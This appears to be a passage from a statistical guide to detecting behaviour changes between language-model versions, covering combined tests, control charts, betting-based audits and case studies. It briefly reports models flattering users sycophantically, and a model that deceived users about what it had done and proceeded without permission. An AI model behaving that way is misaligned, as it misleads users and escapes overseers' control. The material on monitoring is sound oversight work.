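The simplest combined test bears the name of the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who used it in the 1940s. It adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k .$$

If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the sum of $K$ z-scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$, so dividing the sum by $\sqrt K$ gives another z-score, $Z$. In case A, the ten z-scores add up to 5.85, so $Z$ is 1.85, just below the threshold of 1.96. Without the broken category, the remaining nine add up to 9.74, and $Z$ is 3.25. In case B, the single real change gives $Z = 5.63/\sqrt{10} = 1.78$, so the test misses it too.

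Both cases narrowly miss the threshold. An evaluator who decided in advance to look only for worse behaviour would use a threshold of 1.645, and both cases would raise an alarm. The evaluator has to choose the direction beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the sign of the result raises the false-alarm rate to 10%.

Stouffer's sum also implies a choice of weights, because dividing each log ratio by its standard error gives category $k$ a weight proportional to $1/s_k$. This is between equal weights and precision weights. To test an indicator with severity weights, an evaluator should instead divide the whole indicator by its standard error.

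The bigger problem is independence. The statistician Peter O'Brien proposed a version for correlated measurements in 1984, for medical trials that record several outcomes per patient. With $R_{kl}$ the correlation between the errors in categories $k$ and $l$, it is

$$Z_{\text{OB}} = \frac{\sum_k z_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l R_{kl}}} .$$

If each pair of the nine sound categories in case A had a correlation of 0.3, the denominator would be $\sqrt{9 \times 3.4} = 5.5$ instead of 3, and the result would fall from 3.25 to 1.76. The result is no longer evidence of a broad shift once the correlation exceeds about 0.22. O'Brien's second version gives less weight to categories that overlap, but its weights, like other inverse-covariance weights, can be negative.

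### Looking for the largest change

The alternative is to test every category and raise an alarm if any one has changed enough. The *Bonferroni* correction keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the categories. With ten categories, each gets 0.5%, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.81 in either direction. The correction is valid however the categories are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when the correlations are strong.

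In case B, category 10 easily clears this threshold, with a z-score of 5.6. It also does so in case A, but there the alarm is triggered by a fall that the broken grader produced, and the nine real rises go undetected.

With many categories the Bonferroni threshold can be too strict for an evaluator who wants a list of changes to investigate and can tolerate a few mistakes on it. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure of 1995 controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false entries on the list. The evaluator sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

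$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{K}\,q ,$$

and lists that category and all those before it. With $q = 5\%$, about one entry in twenty should be false on average.

The live rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show the difference. If we treat the samples as 200,000 and 700,000 independent replies, seven of the twenty changes pass the Bonferroni threshold of 3.02, and eleven pass the false-discovery procedure. These tests rule out chance in the sampling of replies, but not a change in traffic. A sum can also depend heavily on one category. In the same data, Stouffer's $Z$ over all twenty categories is 4.3, but it falls to 1.5 without lying about tools, which has a z-score of 12.6.

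Between one large change and many small ones lies a harder case, in which a few categories out of a great many have changed a little. *Higher criticism*, an idea of John Tukey's that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004, counts how many results are fairly extreme and compares that with the number chance would produce:

$$HC = \max_{i \le K/2}\ \sqrt K\,\frac{i/K - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}} .$$

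Suppose an evaluator splits each of twenty behaviour categories by ten kinds of task, which gives 200 rates. By chance alone, about 2.5 of them should have z-scores beyond 2.5 in either direction. If eight do, the excess is 3.5 standard deviations, even if none of the eight reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 3.66. Higher criticism takes the maximum of this excess over all such cut-offs, so the evaluator has to find the statistic's threshold by simulation. Donoho and Jin proved that, with a very large number of independent tests, higher criticism detects sparse weak changes whenever any test could. With ten or twenty behaviour categories it adds little, because the result then depends mostly on the smallest $p$-value.

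### Calibrating a trimmed indicator

In case A, the evaluator can legitimately leave out category 10 and report 3.25 only if they would have left it out whatever its result. Suppose nothing has changed in ten independent categories, and an evaluator finds that the sum is not significant. They then drop the category that most opposes the direction they suspect and test the remaining nine at 1.96. If they are willing to do this in either direction, their false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 13%.

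Checking a grader only when its result is unwelcome has a similar effect. The evaluator should instead run every grader on stored replies before looking at any changes, and exclude those that fail a criterion written down in advance. A trimmed mean also makes exclusion automatic, by discarding the largest and smallest values, but it needs its own threshold because those values also depend on chance.

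An evaluator can check for a change with an exact sign-flip test. If nothing has changed, each log ratio is as likely to be positive as negative, so the evaluator can recompute the summary for every possible pattern of signs and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to compare their forecasts with an older method. Nine categories have $2^9 = 512$ patterns, and 24 of these were at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed pattern, which gives the reported $p$-value of $24/512 \approx 0.047$.

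In case A, the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is 0.148. Only 22 of the 1,024 patterns for ten categories give a value at least that far from zero, so $p = 0.021$. The plain mean has a $p$-value of 1, because every pattern gives a value at least as far from zero as the real one. The trimmed mean thus detects the broad shift without anyone having to decide that category 10 is faulty.

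Sign flipping assumes that the categories are independent. When both versions have answered the same prefixes, the evaluator can avoid that assumption by permuting the versions instead:

1. For each prefix, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the grader's verdicts on the two versions' replies in all ten categories at once. If one user supplied several prefixes, swap them together.
2. Recompute the log ratios, sort them again, trim them again and record the indicator.
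3. Repeat this, say, 9,999 times, and count how many of the results are at least as far from zero as the real indicator. The $p$-value is that number plus one, divided by 10,000.

Permutation swaps whole sets of verdicts, which preserves the correlations between categories, and it needs no new replies. However, it would count differences between servers or days as differences between versions, so null tests are still useful. If the new version is the same as the old one and was run under comparable conditions, its indicator is equally likely to take any rank when placed alongside those of 19 null tests, so it has exactly a 5% chance of being the most extreme of the twenty. Nineteen extra runs are expensive, so it seems sensible to use permutation for each comparison and a few null tests to check that permutation gives roughly the right spread.

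### Two alarms

| Invented data, 5% level | Needed for an alarm | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten z-scores | beyond 1.96 | 1.85, no alarm | 1.78, no alarm |
| Trimmed mean, by sign flipping | $p$ below 0.05 | 0.021, alarm | 1, no alarm |
| Largest single z-score | beyond 2.81 | −3.9, alarm about the false fall | 5.6, alarm |

Neither the trimmed mean nor the largest z-score detects the real change in both cases, so a robust indicator needs a second alarm for changes in single categories.

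Two alarms at 5% each could together give a false alarm almost 10% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by splitting the 5% between them, for example 2.5% each. The threshold for the indicator then rises from 1.96 to 2.24 (or its $p$-value must be below 0.025), and the threshold for each of ten categories rises from 2.81 to 3.02. Both alarms sound in case A, and the category alarm sounds in case B.

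The split has only a small downside. The example below reuses the earlier comparison of broad and concentrated shifts, with twenty equally noisy categories and a plain average as the indicator.

| Invented example, $K = 20$ | Average alone | Largest change alone | Both alarms, 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shift: all log ratios at 0.12 | 77% | 15% | at least 67% |
| Concentrated shift: one log ratio at 0.80 | 15% | 84% | at least 78% |

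Using both tests lowers the chance of detection by at most ten percentage points compared with using only the better one, whereas choosing the wrong single test would lower it by more than sixty. The split need not be equal. If the developer worries most about single severe regressions, the category alarm could get 4% and the indicator 1%. Within the category alarm, the evaluator can also give a larger share to the most serious behaviours, provided that the shares still add up to the total and nobody changes them after seeing the results.

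The case for the second alarm is even stronger in live traffic, where only about the largest quarter of changes between ChatGPT deployments exceeded ordinary variation. A summary of the typical category may therefore mostly reflect changes in traffic, while about five of the twenty categories provide most of the evidence about the model. The standard error for these comparisons should come from past variation within a deployment, because sampling error alone would make ordinary changes in traffic look significant.

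### Watching a model week after week

A company that checks a model every day makes hundreds of decisions about whether its behaviour has changed, and each one could be a false alarm. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company tests fresh data daily, and the behaviour never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after thirty days.

Pooling all the data collected so far before each test only slows the growth in the risk of a false alarm. With equally spaced tests on a growing sample, the risk is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

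Factories faced this problem long before language models existed, and engineers solved it with control charts. The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence of a lasting rise. If $z_t$ is the indicator's z-score in week $t$ relative to a fixed reference, then

$$C_t = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_t > 4 .$$

Subtracting 0.5 each week pulls the sum back to zero while behaviour is unchanged, and suits an evaluator who wants to detect a rise of about one standard error. The evaluator can detect falls with a second sum that reverses the sign of $z_t$.

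The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, is a running mean in which older weeks count for less and less:

$$E_t = 0.2\,z_t + 0.8\,E_{t-1}, \qquad \text{alarm when } |E_t| > 0.99 .$$

In the following invented series, the model's behaviour worsens by a little more than one standard error from week 5 on.

| Invented week | z-score | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
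| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.5, alarm | 0.92 |
| 11 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.05, alarm |

No single week reaches 1.96, yet the CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10 and the EWMA in week 11. The EWMA is slower here mainly because its limit is stricter. If nothing changes, it gives a false alarm about once in 500 weeks on average, and the CUSUM about once in 340. A rule that raises an alarm when any single week is beyond three standard errors has a similar false-alarm rate, about one in 370 weeks, but it would take about 44 weeks on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard error, compared with about eight for the CUSUM.

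These figures assume that the weekly errors are independent, which is doubtful for live traffic. School holidays can shift traffic for several weeks, and a chart that accumulates small deviations will also accumulate the ones caused by these shifts. Shared prefixes remove much of this problem.

The reference can also cause false alarms. If the evaluator measured the old version only once, on a sample no larger than a weekly one, the chance error in that measurement shifts every later z-score in the same direction. In about a quarter of cases this constant shift exceeds 0.5, and the CUSUM then climbs towards an alarm although nothing has changed. The evaluator can fix this by measuring the reference on a much larger sample or by running the old version again each week.

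### Betting on a difference

Control charts limit how often false alarms occur. An evaluator who wants a firmer guarantee can use tests built on betting, which keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below 5%, no matter how often the evaluator looks or when they stop.

An evaluator can test for a change by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets only on prefixes where exactly one of the two versions misbehaves. The gambler stakes half of the current wealth on the new version each time, so the wealth grows by half if the new version misbehaved and shrinks by half if the old one did. If both versions are equally likely to misbehave, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every reply and declare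 a change if it reaches 20 dollars, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

In case B, category 10 has 35 flags from the old version and 105 from the new one. If no prefix led both to misbehave, the new version is the culprit in three cases out of four, and the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

$$0.75\ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 = 0.131$$

per flag. Since $\ln 20$ is 3.0, the gambler needs about 23 flags, which would take roughly 16,000 prefixes instead of 100,000. Watching all ten categories with a Bonferroni correction raises the target to 200 dollars and the number of prefixes to about 29,000.

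Staking 90% of the wealth on each bet would lose money even in case B, because the occasional heavy losses would outweigh the gains. Small changes also take longer to detect than in a test with a fixed sample. For the 18% rise in category 3 of case A, even the best constant bet would need about 880 flags, twice as many as the two versions produced.

### An auditing test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to this problem. An auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and a scoring function rates both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. In place of a fixed stake, a small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, and its output determines the next bet. If $b$ is the baseline's score and $b'$ the current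 model's, each pair of replies multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}} .$$

The network's outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the wealth never becomes negative. At a 5% significance level, the auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 20.

The *tolerance* $\epsilon$ is how much change the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any network of the permitted kind could produce. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the gambler cannot expect to gain and the guarantee against false alarms holds. With $\epsilon = 0$, the test is for any change in the scores.

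The first experiments used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The team removed their safety training by training them further on 50,000 unsafe answers, and saved ten increasingly altered copies of each. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored their replies to public prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. In 48 runs per copy, with zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the Llama copies closest to the original. It needed only a few hundred prompts to detect larger changes.

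To count false alarms, the team compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. When the team did the same with the ten altered copies of Llama, nine gave no false alarms and one gave two in 24 runs (8%). A true error rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time, so this result does not contradict the guarantee.

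The researchers also compared their test with a repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, which they ran again after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false-alarm rates of 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% for the three models, and the betting test gave 4.2%, 0% and 0%. Those percentages stand for four false alarms against one in 72 runs each, which is weak evidence. The mathematical case against repeated classical tests is much stronger than this experiment. (The classical test may have done better than expected because both samples answered the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the test assumes.)

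### Choosing how much change to tolerate

A tolerance of zero is often too strict, since nearly any retraining changes something. Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the distance produced by a harmless change. When they altered only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as the temperature, its toxicity scores moved by a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test detected a change in all five copies of Llama that they had trained on unrelated tasks, in every run of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of the five, whose training included converting code to text and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

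The detection rate fell, as it should, when the team raised the tolerance towards a copy's true distance. For one copy, 3 of 24 runs still raised an alarm at two tolerance settings above the estimated distance. This could be chance, since a 5% error rate would give three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The estimated distance may also have been too low.

That estimate is the weakest part of the method. The measured distance between Llama and its altered copies kept growing as the network received more training data, up to the whole data set, so the researchers averaged an early and a late estimate as a rule of thumb. In a second experiment, on translation, the result depended heavily on the tolerance. The team set it to the distance between Llama's scores with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included examples. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama this was 0.007, and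 the test distinguished Llama from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 samples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama the examples made a much larger difference, so the tolerance was 0.06. The test then detected no change in up to 600 samples, although the multilingual model's average score was 55% higher than Llama's with the plain prompt.

An absolute tolerance can miss large changes in rare misbehaviour. When a grader returns only yes or no, the distance is at most the difference between the two rates. GPT-5.4's most common category had a live rate of 322 per 100,000 replies, or 0.0032, so it could vanish without exceeding a tolerance of 0.0038. The finding that "hundreds of prompts" are enough applies to toxicity scores, to which every reply contributes. Hundreds would be far too few for a rare behaviour. An evaluator of rare behaviours should state the tolerance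 as a log ratio, for instance one equivalent to a 20% rise, and expect to need tens of thousands of prefixes or more.

The team says its test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection without lowering the eventual detection rate. The zero-tolerance test can take scores for several behaviours together, but the method cannot set a separate tolerance for each. The researchers suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction when separate tolerances are needed.

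### Later tests for many behaviours and for no change

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies how an auditor can test many streams of data at once. With one gambler per stream, the Bonferroni rule raises an alarm when the richest gambler's wealth reaches $k/\alpha$, for $k$ streams at level $\alpha$. The expected time to an alarm then grows with $\ln k$, even if every added stream contains evidence of a change. Multiplying the gamblers' wealth uses all of that evidence, and averaging it is another option. Choosing between the richest gambler and the product is the sequential counterpart of choosing between the largest z-score and the sum. The paper's balanced test takes about as long as the Bonferroni rule when only a few streams have changed. When many have, its time to an alarm shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

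Multiplying the gamblers' wealth is valid only if their streams are independent, which behaviour categories counted on the same replies are not. If two gamblers always win and lose together, the product of their wealth grows on average even when the coin is fair. Averaging their wealth is valid under any correlation. A cautious evaluator could therefore split the starting dollar between one gambler who bets on the robust indicator and others who bet on single categories, and raise an alarm when their total reaches $20.

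Failing to raise an alarm is not evidence that nothing has changed, since the gambler may simply have run out of data. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, address this with a test that can also conclude that a change is negligible. They score each prompt 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average $\theta$ is the change in accuracy, and the evaluator sets a tolerance $\delta$. Four gamblers share the data:

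- One bets that $\theta$ is above $\delta$. If this gambler succeeds, the update is an improvement.
- One bets that $\theta$ is below $-\delta$. Success means that the update made the model worse.
- Two bet that $\theta$ is below $\delta$ and that it is above $-\delta$. If both succeed, the change is negligible.

Each gambler's wealth must reach $2/\alpha$, or 40 at the 5% level, because a decision is wrong only if one of two gamblers whose claims are false reaches that threshold.

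The method also reduces the human labelling needed. A language model judges every prompt, and people label only some of them to correct it. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual practice of labelling the prompts on which the judge is unsure can work badly with betting. If people rarely check a prompt on which the judge is 99% sure, one surprising label would count so heavily that the gambler has to keep every stake small to avoid ruin. In their tests, the usual design needed *more* labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own design labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the judge's prediction could be wrong in the harmful direction, and it needed fewer labels in total than every other method they tried. The experiments measured correct answers to questions, whereas for a rare misbehaviour $\delta$ would have to be far smaller and both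 versions would score 0 on almost every prompt.

A long-running monitor has one more difficulty. If a model behaves well for a year before it changes, a gambler who bet on a change throughout has little money left when the change comes. Change detectors avoid this by giving a new gambler a dollar every week and adding up everyone's wealth. If $S_t$ is the factor by which week $t$ multiplies each stake, the total is

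$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,S_t ,$$

and an alarm at $M_t \ge 200$ guarantees an average wait of at least 200 weeks before a false alarm. This gives up the promise about *ever* raising a false alarm in exchange for speed, much as a CUSUM does. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) takes up this kind of monitoring for unstructured data.

### Testing for any difference at all

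Other tests need no list of behaviours and check only whether two versions' outputs come from the same distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test one prompt at a time. Their method draws several replies from each version and converts every reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the similarities among the old replies with the similarities between old and new replies. If the versions are the same, these two sets of similarities should look alike. To get a $p$-value, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the versions many times and repeats the comparison each time.

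Comparing meanings keeps the test from reacting to paraphrase. "We suggest radiation therapy" and "Radiation therapy is suggested" have different probabilities but nearly the same embedding. However, the test can detect only changes that the embedding captures. Rauba and colleagues point out that a non-significant result means the test detected no shift in meaning, not that the two distributions are identical.

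With enough replies, any difference becomes statistically significant, even a friendlier greeting, so the researchers report an *effect size* separately from the $p$-value. It measures how far the two sets of similarities differ, but a larger effect isn't necessarily more harmful. For example, a new habit of ending replies with a question could easily produce a larger effect than dangerous advice in one reply out of 10,000.

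Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a cruder measure in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on running language models safely. The measure is the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or asking a person. They stress that a value above zero is not in itself a failure, since an update may have improved outcomes, and that the measure misses changes in the content of an answer. An evaluator would also have to subtract the share that changes in a null test.

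A test of this kind is a good first step for an outsider who suspects that a company has quietly replaced a model, because it needs no graders and can detect changes that nobody thought to look for. It cannot show whether the new model behaves worse. Determining that requires graded replies and a tolerance set in advance for each behaviour.

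## Finding out what caused an alarm

An alarm means that chance is unlikely to explain a measured change, but the cause could be the model, the traffic or the measuring procedure. The evaluator should start with checks that need no new replies from the model, because they cost little and can expose a faulty grader before anyone pays for new comparisons.

### Contributions, grader and transcripts

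First, the evaluator lists how much each category contributes to the indicator. In a weighted mean, category $k$ contributes $w_k \hat d_k$. In case A of the invented data, the trimmed mean is 0.148, and the eight categories left after trimming each contribute between 8% and 17% of it. No category dominates, so the evaluator should look for something that affects many behaviours at once, such as retraining or a new system prompt. A median or a Huber estimate cannot be split into contributions this way, but the evaluator can recompute it ten times, leaving out a different category each time. The list should also include trimmed categories, such as category 10 in case A.

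Next, the same grader judges old and new replies again, in random order and without version labels. For rare behaviours, the evaluator should regrade every flagged reply from both versions, because a random sample would contain too few flags. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 replies contains on average only 0.35 flagged replies. Regrading only flagged replies can remove flags but not add them, so both counts can only fall, and some borderline flags will disappear in both versions. The evaluator should therefore check whether a much larger share disappears in one version than in the other. To find cases that the current grader misses, the evaluator has to run a second grader on the unflagged replies as well.

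Then someone reads the transcripts behind the largest changes. If both versions answered the same prefixes, the most useful transcripts are those where only one version misbehaved. The reader should not know which version wrote which reply. If readers confirm 30 flags out of 30, the false-flag rate is probably below 10%. Readers can also find that most of the flags involve one tool, one language or one optional setting, which suggests where to look next.

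### Repeating the comparison on fixed conversations

If the alarm came from live traffic, the evaluator then has both versions answer the same fixed set of conversations. If it came from shared prefixes, the evaluator draws new prefixes, because when a category raises an alarm by having the largest change of ten, part of that change is probably due to chance.

Without this step, people can argue for weeks about numbers that are not comparable. In April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse, and some cited falling benchmark scores. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests, and said he saw only limited differences where the sets overlapped. His objection was sound, although Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse.

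The newsletter Tech Trenches describes a public tracker, LiveNerf, that avoids this problem. It asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code, and runs a control model alongside. If both models' scores fell on the same day, the likely cause would be the tracker or something else they share. But LiveNerf can't detect changes in settings it holds fixed. These include the reasoning effort, so it would miss a change in the product's default.

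### Four rates that separate model and traffic

When a live rate rises after a release, the evaluator can separate the model's effect from the traffic's with a crossed design:

1. Draw equally large samples of prefixes from the weeks before and after the release, using the same selection rule.
2. Have both models answer all of these prefixes during the same days, with the same tools and settings.
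3. Mix the four sets of replies and give them to one frozen grader.
4. Calculate the four rates.

In this invented example, each set contains 100,000 replies, so the rates per 100,000 are also the counts.

| Invented example | Conversations from the old period | Conversations from the new period | Effect of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model answers | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| New model answers | 22 | 66 | × 3 |
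| Effect of the model | × 1.1 | × 2.2 | |

From the old model with old conversations to the new model with new ones, the rate rises from 20 to 66, a factor of 3.3. On the old conversations, the new model misbehaves 10% more often than the old one. With the old model, the new conversations raise the rate by 50%. If those were the only effects, the new model's rate on the new conversations would be $20 \times 1.1 \times 1.5 = 33$. It is twice that, and this extra factor of 2 is the *interaction*. In log ratios,

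$$\ln\frac{66}{20} = \underbrace{\ln 1.1}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\ln 1.5}_{\text{traffic}} + \underbrace{\ln 2}_{\text{interaction}} = 0.10 + 0.41 + 0.69 .$$

More than half of the rise therefore comes from the combination of the new model and the change in traffic. The new model does something wrong in a kind of conversation that was rare before its release. A simulation on old conversations would have forecast a rise of 10%, however many conversations it used.

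Interactions are hard to measure precisely because all four counts add noise. If the errors are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/20 + 1/22 + 1/30 + 1/66} = 0.38$, so the z-score of the interaction is only 1.8. The model's effect has a z-score of 3.6 on the new conversations and 0.3 on the old ones. The evaluator can say that the new model is worse on the new conversations, but would need about twice as many replies to be fairly sure that the model's effect differs between the two periods.

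Repeating the comparison on only the first message of each conversation, which excludes the new model's earlier replies, quickly tests where the interaction comes from. If the interaction disappears, the cause probably lies more in how conversations develop than in what people ask for.

### Changing one thing at a time

A version consists of a trained model, a system prompt, tools and settings, so even a clear model effect in the crossed design may have a cause other than training. The evaluator holds the conversations fixed and changes the system prompt, tools, reasoning setting and hardware one at a time. The reasoning setting needs particular care because it can hide most of a change, as it did in Kaplan's experiments.

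Testing changes one at a time can miss the cause when two changes do harm only together. Suppose the old configuration has a rate of 20, adding either a new prompt or a new tool leaves it at 20, and adding both raises it to 60. An evaluator who adds each change separately to the old configuration will find nothing, but one who removes either change from the new configuration will see the rate fall back to 20. It therefore helps to test in both directions. Testing every combination of four changes would take 16 configurations, which is practical for common behaviours but requires many more samples for rare ones.

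Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls to test whether a suspected change has a specific effect or whether any similar change would shift the behaviour. For a system prompt, a placebo could be an added irrelevant sentence of the same length. They also suggest using intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to find when a shift began. If the behaviour appears once and stays, repeatedly halving the interval locates its start among 16 checkpoints in four comparisons.

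### A behaviour without a category

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In small A/B tests comparing the new model with the old one, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy evaluation. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the model.

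OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the misbehaviour. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests also used those ratings as a measure of success, so good results were weak evidence that the model was free of a fault the ratings may have encouraged.

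A summary indicator built from OpenAI's existing tests would not have raised an alarm about sycophancy, because sycophancy had no category and therefore a weight of zero. Sycophancy would have needed its own alarm as well as a category, since a doubling of its rate adds only 0.035 to a plain average of twenty categories, and a trimmed mean might discard it altogether.

The testers' unease was the best evidence OpenAI had, and an evaluator can collect such impressions more systematically. One proposal is to show testers pairs of replies without saying which version produced each, and ask which reply they would rather not release. They would not need to explain what was wrong with it. If they picked the new version's reply in 15 of 20 independent pairs, the $p$-value would be about 0.04.

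OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Before that, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on such grounds. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model had become less lazy, but it deceived users more often about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If laziness had been one of the categories, averaging across them could have hidden the decline in the other behaviours.

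### Tracing an unlisted habit

Another odd behaviour at OpenAI was harmless and much easier to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No test was designed to detect this. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in their check.

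After GPT-5.4, the team took the decisive step of splitting the traffic by setting. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common with that setting as without it. The personality's system prompt made the word more common, but something in the training was also raising its frequency. During training, the frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which in the terms of the crossed design means there was almost no interaction.

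The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without those words in 76.2% of the data sets the team audited. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting, so retiring the personality alone would not have solved the problem.

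### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse replies. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to the systems that run the models. The company at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only when they grew more frequent in late August.

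| Fault | Affected models | What went wrong | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts, and the replies got worse | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers, from 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug, from late August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The software that picks the next word sometimes lost the most probable one | 4 September |

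The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a behaviour became three times as common in the affected replies, its overall rate would rise by 1.6%, and an evaluator would need about 62,000 flags from each period to detect the rise reliably. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error worse, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. The same tripling would raise the overall rate by 32%, and detecting that rise would take only about 200 flags. A summary indicator computed on live replies could have caught the fault at its peak, but would have been unlikely to catch it in the first three weeks.

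Averages over all users also hid how uneven the damage was. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some people got bad responses for a whole session while others noticed nothing. An evaluator should therefore treat sessions as clusters and look at the worst-affected ones separately.

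Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer can overlook them. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. A dated log of every change, next to a daily chart of the indicator for each platform, would have made the connection easier to see.

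The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had masked it until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs (Google's AI chips) but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Because the program was the same on both, only the hardware could explain the difference.

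Customers could have made a similar comparison themselves, because Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same models on other servers. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock. Both services use the same trained model, so if they receive the same prompts at the same time, a lasting difference between them beyond chance points to the way one company runs the model.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, in effect creating a category for a failure that previously had none.

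### Three more changes in 2026

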